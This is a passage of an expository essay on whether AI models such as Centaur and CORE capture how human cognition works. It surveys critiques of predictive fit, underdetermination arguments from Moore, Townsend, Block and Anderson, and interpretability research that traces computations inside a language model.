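| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The numbers are mean losses, so lower is better, but they are comparable only within a row because the tasks offer different numbers of options. Centaur predicted people's choices best in every row. It also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, so it had learned something that carried over to new tasks. However, the specialised model's 0.98 is a weak standard, because guessing among three machines would give 1.10 and the model used settings fitted to the two-machine version.

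### What its authors claim

Binz and colleagues state that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a step towards a unified theory of the mind, which they leave for future research. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Binz's institute announced the result as *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved, told the New York Times that Centaur was "the first model that can do all these types of tasks" in the way a human subject does.

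Binz and colleagues also showed how Centaur could help psychologists find an explanation, using an experiment where people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had each rated both products as good or bad. The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing. Its proposed explanation was that people picked the product with more good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. A formula for this strategy fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much less well than Centaur did.

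They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. Each time, the person had sided with the more reliable expert against the majority. This suggested that people weigh reliability and the number of good ratings together, rather than considering them in a strict order. The revised formula combines two calculations. The first counts every good rating as 1, and the second counts the experts' good ratings as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. Suppose the best expert likes only product X, while the second and third like only product Y. Y wins by 2 to 1 in the first calculation, and X wins by 1 to 0.75 in the second. A person who gives the second calculation more than 80 per cent of the weight will tend to choose X.

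DeepSeek's formula scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 and the revised formula 71.7. The revised formula, which is short and which anyone can read, therefore fitted as well as the 70-billion-weight model. In this example, the researchers learned from Centaur that there was a pattern still to find, but people had to work out the formula that explained it.

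### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

All the losses above come from predictive tests, in which a model forecasts a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. In a generative test, the model performs the whole task alone, and researchers compare its behaviour with people's. A model can do very well on predictive tests and still fail generative ones.

Suppose someone plays two slot machines, A and B. A pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and B does after that. The player picks A 50 times and then B 50 times. A simple rule that doesn't use the payouts gives a probability of 0.99 that the player will repeat the previous choice.

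The rule predicts 99 choices, since the first has none before it. Its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, on each of the 98 repeats and −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, on the one switch. The total is 5.59, so the mean loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A rule that followed the payouts and predicted the switch could easily have a higher loss. If it gave each of the player's choices a probability of 0.9, its mean loss would be 0.105.

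When the rule plays alone, it has a 1 in 100 chance of switching on each go, whichever machine is paying. More than a third of the time, it never switches in all 100 goes. If it is on A when B becomes the better machine, the chance that it tries B within the next ten goes is less than 10 per cent. The predictive test did not reveal this because it gave the rule the player's real choice after every go. The rule failed to predict the player's switch to B, but its next predictions were correct because they were based on the player's new choice.

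In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a rule like this to explain why they had Centaur play alone. In their first task, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices in their data better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and on some runs it chose the same machine throughout. Llama, which had not been trained on human choices, adapted more. A standard learning formula, not people, generated the data in this task, so the test shows that Centaur differed from the formula. Still, people do switch after such a change, so a run that never switches is not a plausible imitation of a person trying to win.

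Their second task did use human data. Players first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But when Centaur played on its own, Namazova and colleagues found that it explored no more with six free choices than with one, and its choices did not improve over the six as people's did.

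This conflicts with what Binz and colleagues had reported for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, and Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did. But a model can match people on average earnings and overall exploration even if its choices change in the wrong way over the course of a game. Namazova and colleagues examined that change directly, so theirs is a more detailed test of what the task was designed to reveal, though they compared Centaur with only 31 participants.

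Binz and colleagues ran two other simulations that Centaur passed. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and others do both. Centaur's runs showed a similar spread, which a model of the average person would not. The other simulation was based on a study in which people predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in economic games, and found the artificial player harder to predict. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial player's moves 35 per cent of the time.

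Namazova and colleagues' last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which has been a standard psychological test for decades but was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model played better than Centaur and also predicted people's choices better. Centaur's success with magic carpets and a third slot machine did not extend to this task.

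### Removing the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices partly from the order in which people make them, it should do fairly well without knowing what the task is. Xie and Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the text contained no task. In other experiments, it did worse than the specialised models did once the earlier choices were removed. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

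Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went on to the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They changed the text in three ways:

- **No instructions:** they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- **Choices only:** they deleted everything except the choices themselves.
- **Misleading instructions:** they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.

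Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But its predictions were best by a clear margin on every task when it had the original instructions, so it made some use of them, or at least of text that resembled its training data.

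The test with misleading instructions is the least convincing part of this evidence. The instructions said to answer "J" every time, but the text that followed showed a person who plainly was not doing so. Anyone asked to predict that person's next choice would do well to ignore the instruction, so Centaur could have understood it perfectly and still not followed it. The result with choices only is much harder to explain away, because the text no longer contained any instructions to understand. There, Centaur was doing what the repetition rule does, though presumably with subtler patterns.

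Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme. Live Science asked the Centaur team for a response but had received none when it published the article.

### A memory for 256 digits

People can usually repeat back about seven digits. Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, as O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They also got it to give reaction times of a millisecond, far faster than any person can press a button, and Bowers called the model "absurd".

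Neither result is surprising for a language model. The digits are in the text it is reading, and a transformer can refer back to any of them. The reaction times in its output are predicted numbers, unrelated to how long the computer takes. Repeating digits is among the best-known experiments in psychology and is easy to put into words, so it falls within the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment expressible in language, even if these tests were unlike the experiments in Psych-101. Bowers and colleagues take the result to show that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. Because it can recall hundreds of items, it doesn't need the shortcuts that people use to work around their limited memory.

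### Other models with a similar fit

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether a model needs training on human choices to match them. They gave five general-purpose language models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1, a document about how rewards work in the two-step task. The models' losses on 300 human choices ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, where lower is better. The published losses for the task were 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.63 for the original Llama. An approximate test found that all five models except Llama 4 Maverick were significantly worse than Centaur.

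If models with no training in psychology can come this close, a good fit on the task is weak evidence that Centaur has learned anything special about human thinking. But the comparison is rough, because the losses were calculated differently. Centaur's loss comes from the probabilities it calculates. Da Pelo and colleagues could not get those for all of their models, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They also found that when they removed the current round's reward from the documents, the losses for two of the models rose to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. Players do not know the reward before choosing, so the good fit may have depended on information they did not have.

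### Centaur's brain scores

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people, who had each made 300 choices in versions of the two-step task that were not in the training data. For every person and every brain region, they fitted a linear map from Centaur's internal activity to two blocks of scans, then used it to predict the third. They reported the correlations between predicted and measured brain activity without dividing by a noise ceiling.

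Centaur predicted the scans better than Llama at every layer compared, and much better than a conventional cognitive model. A second test used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's when all layers were pooled, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

Orr and colleagues think the first result reflects the task. A person's brain and any network that predicts the person's next choice both have to register which option was chosen and whether it was rewarded. Centaur predicts choices better than Llama, so its activity should contain more of the information found in the scans, even if Centaur and the brain process it quite differently. Comparing Centaur with Llama cannot rule out this explanation, because the fine-tuning improved the prediction of choices and of scans together.

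Da Pelo and colleagues showed ordinary language models an example of the activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down 14 such numbers for each choice in the task. The numbers correlated highly with those from real scans, even though a chatbot writing a list of numbers clearly does not work like those regions. Some regions may be more active than others throughout the task, in which case a model could do well by copying the example. Binz and colleagues had predicted how each region's activity changed from moment to moment, which is harder to do by copying. The test is a reason to be cautious about high correlations in general, but it does not explain Centaur's.

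### Orr's argument about mechanism

Orr and colleagues, several of whom build computer models of human thought, praise the data behind Centaur and the scale of the collaboration, but call the model a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of cognition has to state mechanisms, the parts and operations that produce the behaviour, and that Centaur does not propose any. Their objection would apply even if Centaur passed every generative test.

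Orr and colleagues argue that a theory must rule out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or events to become easier to recall as time passes. If someone altered the data in Psych-101 to show these things, the same training would presumably produce a model that predicted them. Pinker and Prince had made the same complaint about a network that could learn to form past tenses by reversing verbs. Orr and colleagues also call Centaur "not even wrong" because, if its predictions had turned out badly, nobody would know what had been refuted. The fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning or any of 70 billion weights.

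They also point out that people and Centaur did not do the same experiments. In one task, people watched colours appear on a screen and had to press a button for one colour and hold back for the other. Centaur received sentences stating which colour had appeared. The task is hard for people because they must hold back a finger that is ready to move, and nothing in the text corresponds to that. The researchers could have given people the written version to see whether they behaved the same way, but did not.

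Da Pelo and colleagues made the complaint about mechanism more specific for the two-step task. They listed four things that psychologists think people do in it and checked Centaur for each:

- learn a little from every reward
- work out where a first choice is likely to lead
- remember the first choice until the reward arrives
- hold only a few things in memory at once

They gave Centaur credit only for remembering the first choice. The verdict on learning is debatable, because Centaur's predictions change as the record of rewards gets longer, even though its weights do not change during a session. A critic needs a reason for counting only changes in weights as learning.

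Binz and colleagues could reply that the product-rating example already shows how Centaur leads to a theory. This fairly answers the charge that there is no path from Centaur to a theory, but it supports a more modest claim, that Centaur helps people find theories. A measuring instrument can do that without being a model of what it measures.

### CORE

The team behind Centaur has not answered its critics directly, but two of its members, Binz and Schulz, have since built a very different model. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, which has 452,608 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur. They now class Centaur as a "black-box" model and write that a good fit to human choices is necessary for a model of cognition but not sufficient. They also make generative tests a main part of their evaluation, as Namazova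 and colleagues had urged.

CORE takes the same kind of transcript as input, converted into speech sounds, but it only writes to memory and reads from it. Each of its six layers stores associations between cues and contents, which fade over time. When a cue comes up again, the layer compares what remains of the stored content with the new content and adds part of the difference to memory. Suppose the stored value for a cue has faded from 10 to 9 and the new value is 13, so the error is 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the layer adds 2, and the cue will now bring back 11. CORE sets the rate of fading and the learning rate at every step, depending on the context. Psychologists had proposed each of these ideas long before, in separate theories.

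Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about seven million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants and is a larger successor to Psych-101. On new participants, CORE's mean loss works out at about 0.44 per choice and Centaur's at 0.65, and CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies. This comparison may overstate the difference, because Binz and Schulz do not report retraining Centaur on Psych-201. A small transformer that they trained on the same data as CORE had a loss of 0.55, and CORE did better than it in all 62 studies.

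CORE then did the experiments alone and reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had reported in people, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of the 11 on learning from rewards. It did worst on language and social judgement, reproducing 7 of 12 effects. CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, so it lacks the general knowledge that many of those tasks require. It also missed some effects that depend on planning, for which it has no mechanism.

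These failures are more informative than Centaur's. When Centaur keeps playing the wrong slot machine, the error can't be traced to a particular part of the model. With CORE, Binz and Schulz could remove one part at a time and see which effects it no longer reproduced. Without fading, it reproduced 42 of the 67 effects. With one layer instead of six, it reproduced 22 and no longer reproduced most of those that involve learning during an experiment.

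They also examined CORE's individual parts. In many learning theories, people adjust less to each new result as they gain experience. CORE's learning rates likewise fell during a game in 89 of the 128 positions in the layer they examined, and in many positions its memories faded faster when one game ended and another began. Nobody had built in either pattern. However, with 128 positions to choose from, the clearest examples are bound to look better than the typical ones.

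CORE partly meets Orr and colleagues' demand, since what it does can be described in terms of memory, error and forgetting. But training still determined how it forms its cues and sets its learning rates, and Binz and Schulz accept that these computations are not interpretable. They call CORE an intermediate step between a classical cognitive model and a black box. CORE was also tested less strictly than Centaur in one respect. Every study used to test it had also supplied training data from other participants, so nobody yet knows how it would do on a new kind of experiment.

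## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

Centaur and CORE both predict people's choices, but they work so differently that they cannot both work as people do. Underdetermination means that the available data fit several different mechanisms equally well. Every science faces it to some extent, but it is a particular problem for psychologists, who mostly have to infer people's mental processes from their behaviour.

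### Sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by supplying inputs and recording outputs. Each of his machines has a finite number of internal states, and the current state and the input determine the next state. Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

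Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. An experimenter presses the button 100 times. A machine with two states would produce these results, but so would a machine that counts the presses and stops responding after the hundredth. A 101st press would rule out that counter, but not one that stops after 101.

If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most 50 states, the experiment is enough to establish how the lamp will always behave, because such a machine cannot count to 100. The experiment still does not reveal the mechanism. A machine with four states in a ring, with the lamp lit in every other one, would behave exactly like the machine with two states. No experiment with the button and lamp could tell them apart, so the experimenter would have to time the machine or look inside.

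### Searching memory

In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits, then showed them a digit and timed how long they took to say whether it was in the list. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people search serially, comparing the digit they are shown with one memorised digit at a time. Many psychologists came to treat any such steady increase in response time as a sign of serial search.

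Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why it is a mistake to infer from average search times alone that a search is serial. Suppose each comparison needs the mind's full capacity for an average of 38 milliseconds. A serial search through four digits then takes an average of 152 milliseconds. A parallel search could start all four comparisons at once, each with a quarter of the capacity, and divide the full capacity among the remaining comparisons whenever one finished. Both searches do the same amount of work with the same capacity, so the parallel search also takes an average of 152 milliseconds.

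Sternberg's results do count against a parallel search in which every comparison runs at full speed, however many there are. Such a search ends when the slowest comparison finishes. The slowest of four tends to take longer than the slowest of two, but each extra digit adds less time than the one before. The last column of the table shows this for comparison times that follow an exponential distribution, a common simple assumption.

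| Digits in the list | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 3 | 114 | 114 | 70 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |

The figures are average search times in milliseconds and leave out everything else a person has to do, such as pressing a button.

Total time alone cannot distinguish the two searches that average 152 milliseconds. After 76 milliseconds, a serial searcher would have finished about two comparisons and not started the rest, while a searcher with shared capacity would have made some progress on all four. Townsend suggests looking for such partial progress by showing people several items very briefly. People who work on all the items at once should often mistake more than one of them for something similar, whereas people who work serially should do this with at most one item, apart from guesses. However,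 the test could not rule out a mind that switched rapidly between items, because such a mind would also make partial progress on all of them.

Other tests can detect a parallel search with spare capacity. In one, five items appear either all together for 200 milliseconds or one at a time for 200 milliseconds each. A serial searcher has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so it should do much worse than when they appear one at a time. The experiments Townsend cites favoured parallel processing.

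In another test, every item on the screen is a target, and people only have to report that they have seen one. A serial searcher can stop after the first item, so extra targets don't change the response time. A parallel searcher usually responds faster with more targets, because recognising any one of them is enough. White (2026) describes this speedup as the typical finding. But a parallel search with a fixed total capacity may not get faster, because each extra target slows the processing of the others.

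Even combining such methods has not settled every case. Indiana University's *short term processing* describes search experiments whose results matched neither the standard serial nor the standard parallel pattern. Signs of serial search appeared when the items looked less alike or when the experimenters presented them one at a time. Both serial and parallel models could fit the data under certain assumptions.

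Townsend objects to calling such results "serial" by convention, because other researchers soon take the convention for a fact. He also notes that if people take no longer to search through more items, that can be strong evidence of parallel search, but if they do take longer, that shows only that their capacity is limited.

### Block's table of conversations

Moore's experimenter could always run one more test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine with stored replies that would behave sensibly in every possible test of a given length. A large team of programmers would list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

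When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and continues in the same way. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

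Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, but he didn't think the process had to be human. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test. If the interrogator had only 1,000 possible sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the machine's table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hanoch Ben-Yami instead argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

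Shieber's reply doesn't refute Block's claim that process matters, but it makes the example less worrying in practice. Anyone who knows that a machine fits inside a building can rule out that it works from a complete table of conversations. Knowing this plays the same role as the limit on the number of states in Moore's box. It doesn't rule out the Martians, who behave like people without storing their replies.

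### Pictures or descriptions?

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. In one experiment he used as an example, people see a tilted letter, such as R, and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer when the letter is tilted further, which suggests that they rotate a mental picture.

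A picture model could store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turn it a little at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored R. Anderson's alternative lists the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, and stores one number for the tilt of the whole letter. It changes that number in steps of the same size as the picture model's. If the letter is tilted by 120 degrees and each step is 10 degrees, both models take twelve steps.

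His general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a model stores information in a format I, changes it with a process T, and produces a response with a process D. Let *f* be any translation into a second format that loses nothing, so that one can translate back with *f*⁻¹. A second model stores *f*(I) and imitates the first as follows:

1. To imitate T, it translates back with *f*⁻¹, applies T, and translates the result forward with *f*.
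2. To respond, it translates back with *f*⁻¹ and applies D.

The second model goes through matching steps and gives the same responses. It also gives the same reaction times if it can do each set of translations as fast as the first model does T. Anderson thought that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out translations that fast. He added that there is usually a shortcut, such as changing a single number that represents the tilt.

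Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that such a translation always exists between rival theories, and argued that different formats can produce qualitatively different performance. For example, a description that lists only lines and angles would leave out a smudge that the grid records, and no translation could recover it. Zenon Pylyshyn also criticised the argument, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

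Anderson thought that simplicity, efficiency and evidence from the brain might narrow the choice between pictures and descriptions, although he doubted that the brain evidence of his time could settle it. He also pointed out that a model can be refuted if its format and processes are both specified, and that refuting it refutes every model that makes the same predictions. He considered it more useful to build one complete model that fits the data than to argue about pictures and descriptions in general.

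### Why good prediction does not prove likeness

Many arguments that a model works like a person have the same form. A model that worked like a person would predict some result, this model predicts it, and therefore this model works like a person. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin pointed out in 2023 that this is invalid. Rain would make a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed it. The reverse argument is valid. If a model that works like a person must predict a result, and this model does not, then it does not work like a person.

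A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model has the right mechanism, but it can still be evidence for it. As with shared mistakes, the evidence is stronger if other mechanisms would probably not have led to the same prediction. In memory-search experiments, response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items in memory are weak evidence of serial processing, because a parallel search with shared capacity predicts them too.

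In a 2026 press release on EurekAlert!, Guest and Iris van Rooij compare AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides without explaining them. The comparison fits a model that only has to forecast choices. It fits models such as CORE less well, because researchers can remove a part of CORE and test what changes.

Da Pelo and colleagues include a second step in the ascription fallacy. Once people have inferred that a machine works as humans do, they explain its output with the theory psychologists use for people. If a chatbot stops following an instruction in a long conversation, for example, someone might blame its limited short-term memory. That theory rests on experiments with people, and the chatbot's mistake doesn't show that it applies to chatbots.

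They think the risk is especially great with Centaur because it was trained to match human choices. They propose treating behaviour as only part of the evidence and judging models on how closely their inner structure corresponds to a person's, how many abilities they cover, and how well their performance matches a person's. They also accept that a similar structure alone would not show that a machine has a mind.

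### Van Rooij's argument that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required becomes impractically long as situations become more complex. If so, current AI systems are at best "decoys", however human they seem.

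They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that responds as a person might noticeably more often than chance. If there are 100 possible responses to a situation and a person might give any of five, chance is 5 per cent. The program needs to do only somewhat better than that, and she needs to find one only some of the time.

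The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, one receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. Either some short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and one has to say which. Someone with Dr Ingenia's learning method could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no efficient method like hers can exist.

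*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a computer can efficiently generate, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones, although this is an easy task.

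One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones that scramble information so that nobody can recover the input. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold little in memory and would need to write down intermediate steps. The procedure may be much easier to learn from examples that include those steps. Without them, the task may be impossible, but for an uninteresting reason, much as nobody can predict a coded message without the key.

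Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands, but he does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. Centaur's success at predicting choices does not show this either, because a theorem about how difficulty grows is compatible with success in some situations. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether a particular model works like a person.

### Reasons to interpret machines in human terms

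We cannot observe other people's thoughts directly either. We infer that they think because this explains their behaviour better than any rival explanation does, a form of reasoning philosophers call inference to the best explanation. How well it works for a machine depends on how good the rival explanations of its behaviour are.

Besides observing other people's behaviour, we know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. Neither is true of a language model, and the fact that people wrote the text it learned from is a strong rival explanation for why its output seems human. Its fluency is good evidence that it has learned something general, but much weaker evidence that it works the way people do.

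To take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will act sensibly given them. These predictions don't require knowing how it chooses its actions. Nobody could follow Deep Blue's calculations during a game, but any good player could predict that it would take an undefended queen. Dennett thought that having beliefs is little more than being reliably predictable in this way. On his view we can say that Deep Blue wanted to win, though Block would object that its inner process matters too. Neither view implies that Deep Blue chose its moves as Kasparov did.

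A language model learns to predict what people write, which is a further reason to use human psychology in particular. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that it used words such as "wisdom" partly because it expected Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given the role of human text in its training. It also thought some human-like qualities might be worth encouraging. If developers train a model to show such qualities, human terms should predict its behaviour better, whatever the mechanism.

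The argument from training works best for behaviour that writing reflects, such as belief bias, which it correctly suggests models will show. It is a poor guide to limits that come from having a human body and brain, as Centaur's recall of 256 digits shows. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) accepts that networks may not learn in a way that is plausible for people, but argues that a good network model of higher human thinking would still be a theoretical achievement.

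Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, defends using psychological words for AI models, but doesn't claim that the models have minds like ours. He notes that we already say a forklift "lifts", and that "computer" was once a job title. He thinks a human term is misleading if it implies abilities the machine lacks, but that avoiding the term can also mislead, by implying that the machine lacks abilities it has. He objects when people infer "it can't discover anything new" from "it can't really think". EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture had already shown that the inference fails.

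### Anthropocentric bias

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the opposite error to the ascription fallacy "anthropocentric bias". It takes two forms. People may conclude that a machine lacks an ability because it failed a test for some irrelevant reason. They may also dismiss a real success because the machine used a different method from ours.

GPT-4 scored poorly on the faux pas test because it avoided committing to an answer, a reason irrelevant to the ability being tested. Block's Martians are an example of having an ability but using an unfamiliar method. A critic may rightly say that a machine that differs from people in either way is a poor model of them, but would need a separate argument to show that it lacks the ability.

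Scientists have made similar mistakes about animals. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts how nineteenth-century writers freely attributed human motives to animals. In 1882 George Romanes described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a stricter rule, now known as Morgan's canon. It says not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough.

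Morgan's dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn the trick gradually after doing it by accident, but a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that his rule allows an explanation in terms of a higher ability if there is independent evidence that the animal has that ability.

Behaviourists went much further than Morgan. John Watson wrote in 1913 that psychology should stop referring to consciousness, and for decades many scientists avoided explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions. They ran careful experiments, but mostly on simple actions such as pressing a lever, which gave animals little chance to show anything more complicated. When Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees using sticks to catch termites in 1960, many scientists were sceptical.

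Some animals failed tests that did not suit their bodies. Gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground, apparently because their hands are adapted to swinging through trees and bad at picking things up from a flat surface. They used the tools readily when researchers hung them from a branch. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small. Birds can solve difficult problems without a neocortex, which surprised scientists who had associated such abilities with that part of the mammalian brain.

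The essay compares the hanging tools to the instruction "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 often got mathematical word problems wrong when asked for an immediate answer, but could solve some of them when the prompt included that instruction. The comparison supports changing the test, but not concluding that a model resembles an animal. We share ancestors with chimpanzees, which gives us a reason to expect similar mechanisms. The essay notes that language models share no evolutionary history with us, whereas even octopuses and bees do.

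### Experiments that narrow the choice

Researchers can guard against both errors by testing explanations that predict different results. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces Melanie Mitchell as a critic of current methods. She recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists cannot rely on what their subjects say about themselves, so they have to think of other explanations for a success and design controls to rule them out. For Clever Hans, the control was a questioner who did not know the answer.

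Researchers can alter a task to test a model's success, as Ullman did with the transparent bag. They can also test a failure they suspect is misleading, by changing the wording, allowing more time or explaining the task better. If the model fails every fair version, the case that it lacks the ability becomes much stronger.

Comparing at least two models of the mechanism also helps, if researchers look for a condition in which the models predict different results. Sternberg's experiment could not distinguish a serial search from a parallel one with shared capacity, however many people took part. An experiment that revealed partial progress could distinguish them with far less data. Researchers should ideally write down each model's prediction beforehand, because they can easily adjust a model afterwards until it fits.

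Comparing people with machines also requires testing them under similar conditions. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study in which language models had done worse than people at judging sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. Matching conditions may also mean removing a machine's advantage, such as access to a written record of earlier moves that people had to remember.

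A result from one carefully matched task may not extend to others. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that researchers should test theories on more varied and realistic tasks, because these can produce different behaviour and make different demands on the brain. Townsend had found such differences in much simpler experiments, where people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel but had to compare complicated ones one at a time. A model that matched people on simple patterns could therefore be wrong about how they compare complicated ones.

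## Evidence from inside language models

Anyone with a copy of a language model can read the activity of every unit, change any of the numbers and run the same text again, whereas Edward Moore's experimenter could never open the sealed box. But a model has billions of weights, and training produces no record of what any of them is for. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity represents and how it leads to the output.

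### How to trace a computation

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes it. Many of these neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time, as researchers once hoped to do. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several neurons.

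Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes their method.

1. They train a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons. It has 30 million units, which they call features, and only a few of these are active at a time.
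2. They look at texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the output, and keep only the strongest connections.
4. They go back to the original model, weaken or strengthen the activity that corresponds to a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the connections predict.

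Without the last step, they would know only how the imitation works.

Researchers traced the connections between features inside Claude as it answered a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have memorised. The connections ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped "Texas". When the researchers weakened the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the intermediate step of identifying Texas helps to cause the answer, whereas a brain score measures only a correlation.

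### How language models add

Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at the same time:

- **Size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

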